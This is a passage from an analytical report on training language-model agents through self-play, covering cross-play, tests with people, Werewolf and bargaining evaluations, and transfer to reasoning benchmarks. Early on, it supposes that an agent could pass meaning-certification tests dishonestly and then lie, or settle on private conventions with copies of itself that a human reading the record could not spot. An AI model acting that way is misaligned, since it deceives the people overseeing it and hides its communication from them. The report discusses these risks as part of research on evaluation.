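The procedure keeps disagreement low mainly by removing words. Even agents that gave words identical meanings lost about a third of their vocabulary, and in 95 of the 100 simulations where meanings were very different, no words were left. When one agent's meanings changed after certification, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. A new round of tests removed the affected word, which brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent. The paper also reports that certification reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent in a content moderation task.

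The procedure assumes that agents answer the tests honestly, but an agent with something to gain could pass them and then use the words differently. Certification also doesn't make messages truthful, since an agent can know what "rock" means and still lie about holding it.

Agreement between two agents also doesn't guarantee that people share their meaning. If both agents call the ground a tree, the word passes a test of agreement, though a person reading the public record could spot the problem. The convention about Mike's hat would be harder to catch. Both agents would correctly say that Mike has a hat in both pictures, and nothing in the record would show that they had started using the sentence to pick out only one of them.

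## Does what agents learn carry over to new partners, people and other games?

Some of what agents learn carries over. Agents trained with copies of themselves have scored several times as high with people as they did before training, and others have improved on reasoning tests or at games they never trained on. Doing well with new partners in a familiar game doesn't show that an agent will do well in a new game. An agent may also improve at a new game that it has only played with its own copy, which leaves open how well it would play with other partners. Most of the evidence on new games and reasoning comes from training without free-form messages.

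### A good score with a copy

In self-play, an agent's partner shares all its habits, including the bad ones. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Deal or No Deal and have agreed that she gets three of the five books and he gets two. Each book is worth one point to either of them, but they score only if their written proposals add up to five. The table shows the average score per player.

| | Bob writes his own share | Bob writes Alice's share |
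|---|---|---|
| **Alice writes her own share** | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Alice writes Bob's share** | 0 | 2.5 |

If one training run produced agents that write their own share and another produced agents that write their partner's share, both runs would look equally successful in self-play. The problem appears when an agent from one run meets an agent from the other, and both write "three" or both write "two". Pairing separately trained agents is called cross-play. Testing agents with people can expose the same weakness. Liao and colleagues trained agents on the strictly competitive version of the game, and the agents got better at reaching agreements with their own copies. In preliminary tests, however, even the best of them routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

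In theory, strict competition should be the safest case for self-play. If two strategies form an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, each guarantees its player a certain average result against any opponent. Equilibria in cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Both cells with a payoff of 2.5 in the table are equilibria, but if each player follows a different one, the payoff is zero. The zero-sum guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, though, and the strictly competitive agents had also learned from games in which two copies merely submitted matching proposals.

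Low scores in cross-play can come from different goals as well as from misunderstanding. Cooperators in Trust-and-Split averaged 49.9 with each other but 17.5 against greedy agents, because the greedy agents had a different goal.

### Games with people

Liao and colleagues also tested their self-interested and cooperative agents with people. They recruited 60 English-speaking workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk after a screening survey and three pilot studies. Each worker earned 1 dollar for accepting the task, 10 cents per game and 20 cents per point, which gave people a good reason to bargain seriously. The average worker earned 37.50 dollars, and the study collected 1,175 games.

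The agents' average score with people rose about sixfold in the self-interested game, from 0.8 to 4.9, and about 2.5-fold in the cooperative one, from 4.6 to 11.6. The proportional gain was smaller in the cooperative game mainly because people had already helped the untrained model there, for example by telling it what to propose. They had less reason to help it in the self-interested game.

The next table compares games with a copy and games with people, before and after ten rounds of training. A deal is efficient if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

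| Share of all games | Copy, before | Copy, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, any deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Self-interested, efficient deal | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| Cooperative, any deal | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Cooperative, efficient deal | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

In the cooperative game, about 98 per cent of the trained agents' deals with copies of themselves were efficient, compared with 59 per cent of their deals with people. More than a third of the games with people still ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this to human error. The cooperative agents' conversations had also become much longer during training, which probably made them harder to follow.

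The score of 11.6 can't belong to the fully trained agent. Perfect play would average 15 points per game, so an agent that reaches a deal in 64 per cent of games should average no more than about 9.6. Liao and colleagues note that scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

A second experiment shows why a model's score with a copy of itself can't be used to decide when to stop training. GPT-3.5 first learned from GPT-4's self-interested games and then trained in self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its score with a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. The published percentages suggest each version played about 50 games with people. Since scores run from 0 to 10, the standard error of each average would be at most 0.7, so the drop with people is probably real.

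These people also had practice playing with the agents. If all 60 workers took part, each played about 20 games, which is enough to learn how to handle a confused partner. People playing with the agents for the first time might do worse.

### Who judged the Werewolf agents?

Zhang and colleagues had evaluators read complete games of nine-player Werewolf, but no person played with the agents. In each game, either the untrained or the trained model controlled every player on the villagers' side, and one of five other models played the wolves. The evaluators knew all the roles and could read the villagers' private beliefs and intentions, but they didn't know whether the villagers' model had been trained. They rated each game from 1 to 5 on five scales.

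| Average rating | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

Each average comes from 89 ratings. Of the 74 pairs of games matched by setup and opponent, the trained model was rated higher for influence in 45, the same in 22 and lower in 7. The improvement in human-like play was small enough to be due to chance. Even the trained model scored below the midpoint of every scale.

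It's doubtful that people gave most of these ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited human participants, but they also repeat the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the wolves, because that opponent overlapped with "the evaluator model family". Excluding those games for this reason makes sense only if a model did some of the rating. If a model rated all 74 matched pairs, it supplied 148 of the 178 ratings and people supplied at most 30.

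Zhang and colleagues don't report game by game whether higher persuasiveness ratings went with better results. They told evaluators not to give a high score merely because the villagers had won, but the evaluators could see how everyone voted, so they may have judged a message persuasive because other players followed it.

A separate test gives some indirect evidence. The trained villagers played 100 games against each of nine models and won between 72 per cent (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96 per cent (against Qwen3-4B). Winning seems to have depended more on suspecting the right player than on being followed, though nine opponents aren't many. The villagers' win rate correlated at about 0.91 with how accurately they identified hidden roles, but only at about 0.49 with how often other players followed their voting suggestions. For instance, they won 91 games against Qwen-Plus, where others followed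 their suggestions 59 per cent of the time, and 87 against Qwen-Turbo, where others followed 72 per cent of the time.

The test doesn't include the untrained model, so it can't show how much training helped against each opponent. It also replaced only the wolves. The villagers all still had the same weights, so any private convention among them would still have worked. Putting one trained villager in a team of strangers would test for such a convention.

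### Meeting other trained agents

*EpiAgent* comes closer to true cross-play. Its five kinds of agent, all using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, play every pairing in both roles, with 128 episodes per pairing in each evaluation run. Two, EpiAgent and a version of ReAct, had trained through self-play with reinforcement learning. In Bargaining, where the agents exchange messages, a player earns 1 for a deal at its target price and 0 for a deal at its private limit. Each table cell gives the buyer's reward first.

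| | Trained ReAct sells | EpiAgent sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained ReAct buys** | 0.023, 0.238 | 0.041, 0.304 |
| **EpiAgent buys** | 0.091, 0.261 | 0.085, 0.283 |

These results show no sign of a private convention that only copies of the same agent understand. Such a convention should have made the mixed pairs clearly worse, but the two mixed pairs earned an average of 0.35 between buyer and seller, slightly more than the 0.31 for agents playing with their own copies. The difference is only weak evidence that mixed pairs do better, because some standard deviations are as high as 0.07.

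EpiAgent had the highest average reward in both roles. As a seller, it averaged 0.321 across all five opponents, including a copy of itself, while the trained ReAct agent averaged 0.248 and the untrained one 0.202. In Kuhn Poker, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, EpiAgent had a small advantage. It averaged 0.040 and 0.091 in the two seats, while the trained ReAct agent averaged −0.011 and 0.040.

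Some of EpiAgent's success depends on recognizing its opponent's style. The paper tests this by replacing the agent's guess about that style with a random guess or with the truth. As the buyer against an untrained ReAct seller, EpiAgent earned 0.009 with a random guess, 0.160 with its own guess and 0.197 with the truth. The guess mattered less when EpiAgent was the seller, where it earned 0.406, 0.429 and 0.506 respectively.

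But recognizing an opponent was unusually easy in this experiment. The prompt describes three bargaining styles (patient, balanced and urgent), and every opponent is instructed to follow one of them. A person may not fit any of them. The opponents also share one base model, so they presumably write in much the same way, even though they differ in method.

Results against a single opponent can be badly misleading, even when that opponent is a much larger model. Liu and colleagues trained separate agents on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, then tested them on Pig Dice, which none of them had trained on. The negotiation agent won 98.6 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash but 1.1 per cent against the other two agents, so the high figure evidently reflects Gemini's play more than the agent's.

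### Better play in new games

Yuan and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents on a harder game similar to each training game: Connect Four for Tic-Tac-Toe, Leduc Hold'em for Kuhn Poker and Simple Hanabi for Mini Hanabi. The agent trained on all three games improved by 28.7 per cent in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 per cent in Simple Hanabi. As in the training games, players don't exchange free-form messages. In Hanabi, they can give only the kinds of hints the rules allow.

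In Leduc Hold'em, the agent played against a search program or an equilibrium strategy, so both the game and the opponent differed from those in self-play. In Simple Hanabi, the agent played with a copy of itself, so the result supports a claim about new games but doesn't show how the agent would do with a new partner.

It's also unclear whether the agent carried over anything specific to cooperation. In Simple Hanabi, an agent trained only on Mini Hanabi scored 33.9, compared with 29.8 for one trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe and 29.4 for one trained only on Kuhn Poker. Tic-Tac-Toe doesn't involve interpreting a partner's hints, so much of what these agents share may be more basic, such as keeping track of a game and giving a valid answer.

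An agent trained on one game can get better at that game while getting worse at others. Yuan and colleagues trained one Tic-Tac-Toe agent in self-play and another against a fixed expert.

| Game | Self-play | Fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, moving first | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Connect Four, moving first | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training with the fixed expert produced the better Tic-Tac-Toe player, at least against the strong program used for testing, but that player was worse at the other games in this table.

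Liu and colleagues report much larger gains in new games, mostly because they started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Snake, Pig Dice and Truth and Deception rose from 19.2 to 71.8 per cent after training on three other games. The ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 66.1 per cent without any game training. At Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2 per cent of games and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6 per cent, so the base model could probably barely play.

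Of Liu and colleagues' training games, Simple Negotiation is the closest to the subject of this report. The instruction-tuned model won 46.2 per cent of its games there, more than the trained model (33.2 per cent) and even the negotiation specialist (39.1 per cent). Win rates don't measure whether the agents' messages improved.

### Better reasoning outside games

The claim that has attracted the most interest is that competitive self-play makes models better at mathematics and science questions. Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. They compared self-play with training models to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

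| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two that already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that self-play partly taught the base models to work through a problem and finish with an answer, which the other two could already do. This doesn't fully explain the gains, because the model collapsed instead of improving when it trained against an opponent that played at random, so not just any reward was enough.

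Liu and colleagues think that the models carried reasoning habits over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions, and calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the solutions. The similar frequencies for working through cases are consistent with transfer, but mathematicians also split problems into cases, and a model could have learned this from its original training data.

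Yuan and colleagues independently tested SPIRAL as a baseline, this time starting from a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that could already reason well. They evaluated the model on seven benchmarks, both alone and in two systems that combine several copies of it. In MAD, the copies debate an answer, and in AutoGen they work on it together.

| Average score | Alone | Debating | Working together |
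|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

SPIRAL's gain was 3 points for the model alone and about 1 point in the two systems, far below the 10.5 points with the base model. Almost all of the 3 points came from two benchmarks. On one of them, AQUA, the model's score rose from 39.8 to 51.2 per cent. But the untrained model scored 80.7 per cent on AQUA when its copies debated, which suggests that the single model scored only 39.8 because of how it gave its answers. Much of the AQUA gain could therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

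MARSHAL's largest gains look smaller when counted in questions. When copies of the model worked together on the AIME mathematics competition, their score rose 10 points, which is three more correct answers out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the debating system improved by 7.6 points, or 15 questions out of 198, while the same model working alone got 9 fewer right than before training. The averages of 3.5 and 3.0 points are better evidence than either of these gains.

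The two systems involve communication, so their results hint that training on games without messages can improve discussion. Yuan and colleagues classified the debating system's failures on GPQA-Diamond and found that problems between agents, such as ignoring what another had said, fell by 11.5 per cent after training. They argue that competitive games prepare agents for debate and cooperative games prepare them for working together. The claim about cooperative games isn't well supported, since the agent trained only on poker and the one trained only on Hanabi had the same average, 81.54, when each worked with copies of itself.
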